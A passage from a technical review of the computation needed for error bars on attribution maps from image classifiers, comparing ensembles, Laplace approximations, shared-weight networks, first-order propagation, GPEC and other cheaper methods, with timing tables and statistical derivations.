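Pathology has the largest images in regular use. The lymph node slides that Danese and colleagues explained have sides of 26,880 to 110,848 pixels and contain 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels each. Their classifier cuts a slide into patches of 224 × 224 pixels, encodes each patch with one network and combines the results with another. Each altered slide can require encoding many thousands of patches again.

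They used H100 graphics cards with 94 gigabytes of memory. The times for the masking methods are medians over five slides. They timed WaFR from start to finish and projected the other masking methods' times from 12 timed passes per slide. The times for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients come from one slide. The last column shows each time multiplied by 30.

| Explainer | Passes | One map | Maps for 30 members |
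|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 4 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients | 51 | 3.5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Occlusion | 50 | 5.2 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| WaFR | 164–456 | 16 minutes | 8 hours |
| LIME | 1,000 | 1.1 hours | 1.4 days |
| RISE | 4,096 | 4.4 hours | 5.5 days |
| MoXI | 19,307 | 20 hours | 25 days |
| HiPe | 88,997 | 3.9 days | 117 days |

Danese and colleagues propose WaFR, which masks large regions first and subdivides only those that change the score. HiPe is an earlier search of the same kind, and MoXI examines pairs of patches. ShapBPT could not run on the slides because it would have needed about 1.8 terabytes of memory.

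Anyone who trains an ensemble or turns on dropout already has the network's weights, so the main argument for black-box explainers, that they work without the weights, matters little here. Grad-CAM was also a better explainer than WaFR on these slides. It ranked a random tumour patch above a random non-tumour patch from its surroundings 99 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for WaFR. But an explainer that takes little compute can still do badly. On the ten slides where Danese and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients, it ranked the tumour patch higher only 39 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

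Storing the encoded patches makes the masking methods much faster. Encoding took a median of 37 seconds per slide and was done only once. LIME then took 1.8 seconds and RISE 4.7, because they ran only the small network that combines the patches. An ensemble of 30 members with separately trained encoders would still need about 18 minutes of encoding per slide, because each encoder needs its own stored patches. If all the members share one encoder, each slide needs encoding only once, but the error bars leave out uncertainty about the encoder's features.

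### How many members

All these figures assume 30 members. Whether that is enough depends on which summary the analyst wants. If a pixel's scores are roughly normal across members, the variance of the estimate $s^2$ is $2\sigma^4/(K-1)$, where $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation. Taking the square root halves the relative error, so the typical relative error of $s$ is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}.$$

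| Members | Typical error of the SD | Middle 95% of estimates, as a multiple of the true SD | Average share of the distribution between the lowest and highest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.35–1.67 | 67% |
| 10 | 24% | 0.55–1.45 | 82% |
| 30 | 13% | 0.74–1.26 | 94% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.86–1.14 | 98% |

With five ensemble members, two pixels with the same true standard deviation can differ almost fivefold in the SD map by chance. Halving the typical error in the estimated SD takes about four times as many members, and reducing it to 5 percent would take about 200.

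The formula underestimates the error for scores with occasional extreme values. For large $K$, the relative error is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/K}$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are (3 for a normal distribution). With $\kappa = 9$ the error is twice as large as for normal scores, and 30 members estimate the standard deviation only about as well as eight or nine would for normal scores.

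Summaries of a whole map need fewer members than single pixels do, because chance errors partly cancel across thousands of pixels. In four example pictures from Woerl and colleagues, the norms of the mean map and the SD map seemed to settle after a small number of networks. A ranking by uncertainty may also settle early. In Maganti's segmentation tests, ten dropout passes ranked wrong pixels above correct ones 99.8 percent as well as the full set of passes, with a third of the computation. Neither result shows that the error bar at a particular pixel has the right width after ten passes.

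Percentile intervals need the most members. The 2.5th percentile lies in the tail, where there are few scores. With fewer than 39 members, it is expected to lie below the lowest score, so it has to be extrapolated. Even with 100 members, it depends on the two or three lowest scores. For normal scores, the standard error of the percentile is about $2.67\,\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, compared with $1.71\,\sigma/\sqrt{K}$ for an endpoint calculated as the mean minus 1.96 standard deviations. Percentiles therefore need about 2.4 times as many members for the same precision. They are still the safer choice when scores are skewed or fall into two groups, because the calculated interval fails in those cases.

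Keeping 30 members but computing each one's map from fewer samples saves computation and works for the mean map. However, it inflates the SD map, which contains explainer sampling noise as well as differences between networks. Suppose that with 1,000 LIME samples the explainer's noise variance is a tenth of the variance between networks. With 100 samples the noise variance is ten times larger, so the two are equal, and the SD map comes out 35 percent higher although the networks haven't changed. This noise can be large on images. Danese and colleagues repeated WaFR on ResNet-50 with the network and the picture fixed, redrawing only the 127 random masks, and the resulting maps had an average rank correlation of just 0.53.

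### What researchers have left out

The computation required has limited the evidence on attribution error bars. Woerl and colleagues did all their work on one desktop computer with a single RTX 3090. They chose Imagenette as a compromise between complexity and computation, and used a training schedule that took about a tenth of the usual time. Even so, they ran Integrated Gradients on only a tenth of the validation pictures, and LIME and SmoothGrad on 50. Their SmoothGrad maps, computed on top of Integrated Gradients, need as many evaluations as LIME at typical settings. An average over 50 pictures has about 14 times the standard error of an average over 10,000, so the LIME and SmoothGrad rows of their comparison are the least certain.

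Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro used LIME on a table of house prices but not on images, even though CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels. Schiller and colleagues left out deep ensembles because of the computation they require. On MNIST, they also left out all purely perturbation-based explainers, though their network had just two convolutional blocks and the images were 28 × 28 pixels.

At that size, producing a single set of error bars takes little computation, but testing them takes much more. One of Schiller and colleagues' metrics compares a picture's variance map with those of up to 50 slightly altered copies, and they evaluated 500 pictures in five training splits. The comparisons could therefore require 25,000 additional variance maps. With 30 members, those maps would take up to 37.5 million evaluations for Integrated Gradients and 750 million for LIME. A deep ensemble of 30 would also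 have needed 150 training runs, 30 for each split.

To explain the combined prediction of their 60 networks, Re Depaolini and Hasson ran every masked version of a picture through all 60, which took several hours per picture. If they had kept each network's responses separate, they could have computed 60 individual maps, and error bars from them, without running the networks again.

Danese and colleagues had to limit their computation even without error bars. For two vision transformers, they ran several of the slower explainers on at most 250 of their 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They also used 256 masks instead of 4,096 in their main test of how well RISE locates tumours on slides. Repeating their slide experiments with an ensemble would multiply the computation needed for the explanations by $K$. It is therefore unsurprising that the studies discussed here provide no error bars from retrained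 networks for masking explainers on large pictures.

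## Cheaper ways to obtain the error bars

An ensemble of $K$ networks needs $K$ training runs and $K$ attribution maps for every picture. Some methods reduce this computation by avoiding the extra training, while others replace most of the maps with a formula or a trained model. An analyst can also compute fewer scores per picture or compute error bars for fewer pictures. Most of these ways of reducing computation change which variation the error bars include.

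### A Gaussian around one trained network

The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, and the curvature at that point indicates how far each weight could move before the fit gets noticeably worse. The method uses this curvature to define a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. The analyst draws $K$ sets of weights from the distribution and computes an attribution map for each.

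In April 2026, Chen and colleagues applied this to a classifier of disturbances in power-line signals, with occlusion as the explainer. They ignored covariances between weights and set the variances $\Sigma$ by

$$\Sigma^{-1} = s\,F + \lambda I.$$

$F$ is a diagonal matrix of squared gradients of the log-likelihood, summed in one pass over the training data. The constant $\lambda$ represents the penalty on large weights, and $s$ is a scale factor. The fit took under two minutes on a graphics card. It requires the training data as well as the model file, and storage for one more copy of the weights.

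This saves training but still requires computing a separate attribution map for every draw. With 100 draws and 74 runs of the network per map, error bars for one signal took 7,400 runs and 9.7 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for a single map.

The full covariance matrix is too large to store for most image networks. For ResNet18, with about 11 million weights, it would take up almost 500 terabytes. Other versions of the Laplace approximation keep some of the covariances, such as those within each layer, but the diagonal version drops them all, which can make error bars far too narrow. Take the earlier case in which the data determine the sum of the contributions from dimples and grass, but hardly determine how they divide it. The inverse covariance might be

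$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 99\\ 99 & 100\end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting the whole matrix gives each contribution a standard deviation of 0.71. Inverting only the diagonal gives 0.10, because changing one contribution alone spoils the fit and the diagonal ignores the case where one rises as the other falls. Reducing $s$ widens both error bars, but also widens the error bar of the sum, which was already about right.

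The scale factor is also a problem. Chen and colleagues chose $s = 10^{11}$ and $\lambda = 10^5$ so that the sampled networks matched the original one in accuracy and confidence on held-out data. With an infinitely large $s$, every draw would be the original network and the match would be perfect, so this criterion sets no lower limit on the spread. For a weight that the data do not constrain at all, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, or 0.003. They used $\lambda = 100$ for a smaller network in a framework paper published in May, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1. The sensitivity tests in the April study varied the number of draws and the width of the occlusion window, but not $s$ or $\lambda$.

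Both studies compared the Laplace approximation with dropout and with five-member ensembles. The signals are synthetic, so the true position of each disturbance is known. The table gives the overlap between that position and the highest-scoring part of the mean map, with 1 meaning perfect overlap.

| Method | April study | May study |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.718 | 0.651 |
| Laplace | 0.700 | 0.652 |
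| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.688 | 0.649 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.699 | 0.671 |

The ensemble did worse than a single network in the April study and better in the May study. According to the April paper, the May result may depend on the small network and on using the mean as the summary. The choice of summary can't fully explain the difference, because the table compares mean maps in both studies. The size of the network is one possible explanation, and another is noise, which was present in the May signals but not in the April training signals.

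Good localisation of the mean map is not evidence that the error bars are the right width. One discouraging result comes from the April study, where adding strong noise to the signals cut accuracy from 98 to 12 percent but increased the average distance between the 5th and 95th percentile maps only from 0.117 to 0.155.

Taking fewer draws also reduces computation and is adequate for locating the evidence. In April, localisation scores hardly changed between 10 and 200 draws. Using fewer draws affects intervals more. In the May study, a nominal 90 percent band built from 20 dropout maps contained only 82 percent of further maps from the same network, as theory predicts for so few draws.

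For larger networks, researchers often apply the Laplace approximation only to the last layer, an approach the April paper lists as future work. For attributions, this has the same limitation as dropout in the last layer, because the draws can only reweight features the network already has. Another variant, SWAG, can represent some covariances, but it requires weights saved late in training to fit its Gaussian. All these versions stay close to one solution and do not cover the different solutions that training from new starting weights would reach.

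### Networks that share weights

Ensemble members can also share most of their weights and train together. BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen and two colleagues published in 2020, stores one weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member $k$ two short vectors, $r^{(k)}$ and $s^{(k)}$. The member's own weights are

$$W^{(k)}_{ij} = r^{(k)}_i\,W_{ij}\,s^{(k)}_j.$$

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only two vectors of 512 numbers. One vector rescales the layer's inputs and the other rescales its outputs, and both can reverse the signs of the values they rescale. Since this happens in every layer, the members can respond to pixels differently, as they can under stochastic depth. But they build their features from the same filters, so their attribution maps probably differ less than those of separately trained networks.

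A simpler design has one shared trunk of convolutional layers and $K$ small heads. This can reduce the computation needed for explanation as well as training. LIME and occlusion can run the trunk once on each altered picture and pass the result to all the heads. If the trunk accounts for 90 percent of the computation in a full pass, 1,000 LIME samples for 30 heads take the equivalent of $1{,}000 \times (0.9 + 30 \times 0.1) = 3{,}900$ passes instead of 30,000. Gradient explainers save less computation because each head needs its own backward pass through the trunk.

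However, these error bars include no variation from the trunk, because it responds to each pixel in the same way for every member, as in an ensemble fine-tuned on top of a frozen network. Training three or four separate networks and comparing their SD map with that of the heads would roughly show how much variation is missing.

### A bootstrap with warm starts

Each bootstrap resample normally requires training from scratch, because a network that started from the previous resample's weights would settle in a nearby minimum, and its result would partly depend on images outside its own resample. *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* (Du, Barut and Jin, 2021) replaces the network with one whose training problem is convex, so training reaches the lowest possible loss from any starting point, including the previous resample's weights.

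Their network cuts the picture into patches $z_p(x)$ and computes

$$f(x) = \sum_p A_p^{\top} z_p(x).$$

A limit on the sum of the singular values of the matrix $A = [A_1, \dots, A_P]$ replaces the usual requirement that all patches share a few filters. Starting each resample from the previous solution cuts the number of training steps by about a factor of ten, so 100 resamples take about as much computation as 11 full training runs. Du and colleagues prove that, for a smoothed version of this network, the bootstrap distribution of the scores approaches their true sampling distribution as the data set grows.

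Du and colleagues tested the method on predictions rather than attributions, and the formula suggests why it would be hard to extend to attribution maps. The gradient of $f$ with respect to patch $p$ is always $A_p$, so every picture has the same gradient map. A version with nonlinear units avoids this but still has only two layers, so for photographs of cats and dogs they gave the convex network features from a pretrained VGG16. The maps would then depend on the picture, but the error bars would again leave out uncertainty about the features.

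On those photographs, the average 95 percent interval for a predicted probability was 0.065 wide, compared with 0.072 for an ordinary bootstrap and 0.129 for an ensemble of 20. Du and colleagues treated narrower intervals as better and did not measure coverage. In the linear test by Marx and colleagues, the narrowest intervals had the worst coverage, so the narrower width may not be an advantage. The intervals also describe only the convex network, not a different classifier already in use.

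### A formula in place of sampled maps

First-order propagation replaces the $K$ maps with a calculation. Write the attribution map as a function $R(\omega)$ of the network's weights, and suppose the weights vary by a small random amount $\Delta\omega$ with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. To first order,

$$R(\omega + \Delta\omega) \approx R(\omega) + J\,\Delta\omega, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial R_i}{\partial \omega_j}.$$

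Here $J$ is the explainer's Jacobian. It lists how much each pixel's *score* changes with each weight, unlike the earlier Jacobian of the network's features. The first term on the right is constant, so all the variation comes from the second:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[J\,\Delta\omega\,\Delta\omega^{\top}J^{\top}\big] = J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}.$$

The square roots of the diagonal entries form the SD map. The same derivation works for noise in the image, using derivatives with respect to pixels instead of weights.

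Suppose a score is the product of two weights, 2 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The derivatives are 0.5 and 2, so the formula gives $0.1\sqrt{0.25 + 4} = 0.206$, which is almost exact. If both weights had a standard deviation of 1, the formula would give 2.06, while the true value is 2.29. ReLU units cause larger errors. If a unit's input is 0.1 and has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the unit switches off in 31 percent of draws and contributes nothing to the gradient map in those draws. The formula misses these jumps because it uses only the derivative at the original weights.

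Chiaburu and colleagues compared the formula with sampling for five explainers, on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits and on a network that predicts cars' fuel consumption from nine features. They varied the standard deviation of the noise from one millionth to 0.5.

| Where the noise was | Explainer | Car data | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer's weights | All five | Match | Match |
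| Input | Occlusion | Match | Match |
| Input | Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient | Match | Sampled spread stays high for tiny noise |
| Input | Input gradient, guided backpropagation | Formula always gives zero | Sampled spread stays high for tiny noise |

The zeros occur because the gradient of a small ReLU network is constant around most inputs, so the gradient's derivative is zero. Sampling also gives zero until the noise is large enough to switch a unit on or off, which makes the gradient jump. On the digits, the sampled spread stopped shrinking below a certain noise level, while the formula's prediction kept falling. This plateau disappeared when Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU units, so the jumps seem to be responsible.

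The experiment's design largely guaranteed the match for weight noise, so the match is limited evidence that the formula can supply error bars. The noise affected only the final layer, and a raw class score, its gradient and the change in score that occlusion measures are all exactly linear in that layer's weights. The experiment doesn't show that the formula works for weights deeper in the network, where a small change can switch units on and off.

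Schiller and colleagues adapted the formula to dropout. Switching off unit $j$ changes its activation $a_j$ by $-a_j$ with probability $p$ and by nothing otherwise, which is a variance of $p(1-p)a_j^2$. The masks are independent, so

$$\mathrm{SD}_i \approx \sqrt{p(1-p)\sum_j a_j^2\Big(\frac{\partial R_i}{\partial a_j}\Big)^2}.$$

Software that enlarges the surviving units by $1/(1-p)$ needs $p/(1-p)$ in place of $p(1-p)$. At a rate of 0.2, the uncorrected formula gives error bars that are 20 percent too narrow. The comparison with sampled variances could not reveal this, because it used cosine similarity, which ignores scale:

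| Explainer | Wine, dropout | Wine, DropConnect | Digits, dropout | Digits, DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

DropConnect acted only on the final layer, which explains its high scores. Schiller and colleagues suggest that the formula fails for dropout because activations can be large, so removing one is not a small change. Another likely reason is that slightly changing an activation in a ReLU network usually leaves the gradient unchanged, while dropping the unit removes its whole contribution to the gradient. This would explain why, as they report, the formula often predicted zero everywhere on the digits. Differentiating with respect to the dropout mask instead of the activation would avoid this problem, and for dropout in the final layer it gives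 the exact standard deviation.

The Jacobian is the main obstacle for images. For the digits, with noise in 640 final-layer weights, it had $784 \times 640$ entries, about half a million. For all 11 million weights of ResNet18 and the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, it would have about 550 billion entries and take up over 2 terabytes. Chiaburu and colleagues estimated each column by changing one weight slightly and recomputing the map. ResNet18 would need 11 million maps this way, whereas an ensemble needs 30. Once computed, though, the same Jacobian can be used for any size of noise.

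There is a much shorter route if only one region matters. Let $R_A$ be the total score of region $A$, and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of weight $j$, for instance from a diagonal Laplace approximation. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_A) \approx \sum_j \sigma_j^2\Big(\frac{\partial R_A}{\partial \omega_j}\Big)^2.$$

Automatic differentiation can compute all these derivatives together. For an input gradient, this takes about as much computation as six forward passes, while 30 sampled maps take about 60. Sampling would take less computation when there are many regions. For the 196 patches of a vision transformer, for example, the derivative calculation would take roughly 800 passes.

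### Models that predict the map or its error bar

A trained model can also replace the explainer. CXPlain's explanation model outputs all the scores for a picture in one pass, and FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, does the same for approximate Shapley values. To get error bars for an ensemble, one could compute the $K$ maps for a set of training pictures and train a model to predict the mean map and the SD map from the picture alone. This saves computation only if the analyst then explains many more pictures than the training set contained. The model would also tend to give unusual pictures the error bars of more typical ones, and error bars may matter most for unusual pictures.

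Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, timed several methods on 100 MNIST digits. CXPlain took 9.8 seconds, excluding the time to train its models, while BayesSHAP, which fits a Bayesian version of SHAP's linear model to each image, took almost 12 hours.

GPEC, the method Hill and colleagues propose, took 12.9 seconds. It uses a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function from known values and gives wider error bars where few known values are nearby. Here the known values are attribution maps for a set of pictures. GPEC measures how similar two pictures are by following the network's decision boundary near them. A more winding boundary lowers the similarity and widens the error bar.

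If $k(x,x')$ is this similarity, $\mathbf{k}$ its values between the new picture $x$ and the known ones, and $\mathbf{K}$ its values among the known ones, the variance at pixel $i$ is

$$V_i(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^{\top}\big(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_i^2 I\big)^{-1}\mathbf{k},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the explainer's sampling noise. Only $\sigma_i^2$ depends on the pixel. With a deterministic explainer it is zero, and every pixel in the picture gets the same error bar. GPEC in this form can therefore warn that a picture lies near a complicated part of the boundary, but it can't show which highlighted region to doubt.

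Hill and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimate changes with the network's complexity by training networks with stronger penalties on large weights. The average estimate fell from 0.236 to 0.078 on MNIST and from 0.378 to 0.063 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 0.029 to 0.028 on CIFAR-10. The method keeps the trained network fixed, so its error bars do not include variation from retraining.

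### Regions instead of pixels

The most common way to make the problem smaller is to score regions instead of single pixels. The regions can be square patches or superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. A 224 × 224 picture has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so occlusion takes 197 passes per member instead of 50,177. The covariance matrix of 196 scores fits into 154 kilobytes. A Bonferroni correction also becomes less severe. With 30 networks, a region's mean score must be about 4 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with about 6 for a single pixel. Averaging over a region also reduces noise, but less than it would if the errors were independent, because the errors of neighbouring pixels are correlated.

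The analyst loses detail. In the April signal study, each occlusion window covered a tenth of the signal. For brief disturbances such as notches and spikes, the single network's map overlapped the true position by 3 percent or less, which the researchers attributed to the events being shorter than the window. Small lesions in a scan could disappear in the same way. The division into superpixels also affects the scores, so all members should use the same one. Otherwise the SD map includes differences between the divisions.

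### Error bars for selected pictures

If most pictures don't need error bars, the analyst can skip them. Mikriukov and colleagues propose deciding this by the uncertainty of the prediction, which takes far fewer passes than an explanation. If the uncertainty estimate takes $m$ evaluations, an explanation takes $d$, and the analyst skips a fraction $\nu$ of the pictures, the cost relative to explaining everything is

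$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1 - \nu).$$

With 50 dropout passes, 5,000 LIME samples and half the pictures skipped, $q = 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51$. For error bars from 30 members, $d$ is 30 times larger, so the first term falls to about 0.0003.

Mikriukov and colleagues skip the most uncertain predictions because they expect the explanations for these to be unstable. This often worked on tabular data. On a dried-bean data set, skipping half the cases raised the average stability of SHAP rankings under input noise from 0.82 to 0.94. With LIME on wine data, however, stability fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

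The evidence on images is much weaker. The researchers added noise at seven levels to 100 photographs of tomato leaves. At each step, average uncertainty rose and the average similarity between clean and noisy maps fell. The rank correlation was −1, but it was calculated from only seven pairs of averages. Any two quantities would give the same result if one rose steadily with noise and the other fell. The correlation doesn't show that, at a given noise level, the pictures with uncertain predictions are the ones with unstable maps.

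Prediction uncertainty may also be a poor guide to variation across networks. Woerl and colleagues found no link between the quality of a prediction and the signal-to-noise ratio of its maps. In the April signal study, the spread of the maps distinguished real recordings from the synthetic test signals better than predictive entropy did, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.61. For signals with the wrong mains frequency, predictive entropy did better, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.48. Selecting by predictive uncertainty could therefore miss pictures whose predictions are confident but whose maps vary.

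If the selection skips uncertain cases, the only error bars computed are probably narrow ones. An auditor or a doctor may instead want the full computation for disputed cases and a single map for the rest.

### The methods compared

Several of these methods combine well. For instance, Laplace draws can supply the members for patch scores, and an analyst can compute them only for disputed pictures. A combination has the limitations of every method in it. The table shows savings relative to a deep ensemble or, for the convex network, an ordinary bootstrap.

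| Method | Training saved | Explanation saved | Variation still captured | Evidence on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | All but one run | None | Weights close to one solution | None here; both studies used power signals |
| Shared weights | Most | Most for masking explainers with a shared trunk, otherwise little | Only what the unshared weights can express | Predictions |
| Bootstrap of a convex network | About nine tenths | None | The sample of training data, but not the pretrained features | Predictions |
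| First-order propagation | All but one run | Most for one region, none for a full map | Small changes in the weights, the dropout mask or the picture | MNIST, with noise in the picture or the last layers |
| Explanation model (CXPlain) | All but one classifier, but it adds explanation models | Nearly all, once trained | Errors of the explanation model | Interval widths tested on MNIST |
| GPEC | All but one run | Nearly all, once fitted | Shape of the decision boundary, explainer sampling noise | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
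| Patches or superpixels | None | Most for masking explainers | Same as the method used with them, at lower resolution | Lost detail measured on signals only |
| Selected pictures | None | The skipped share of pictures | Same as the method used with it | 100 leaf photographs, without a test of the selection |
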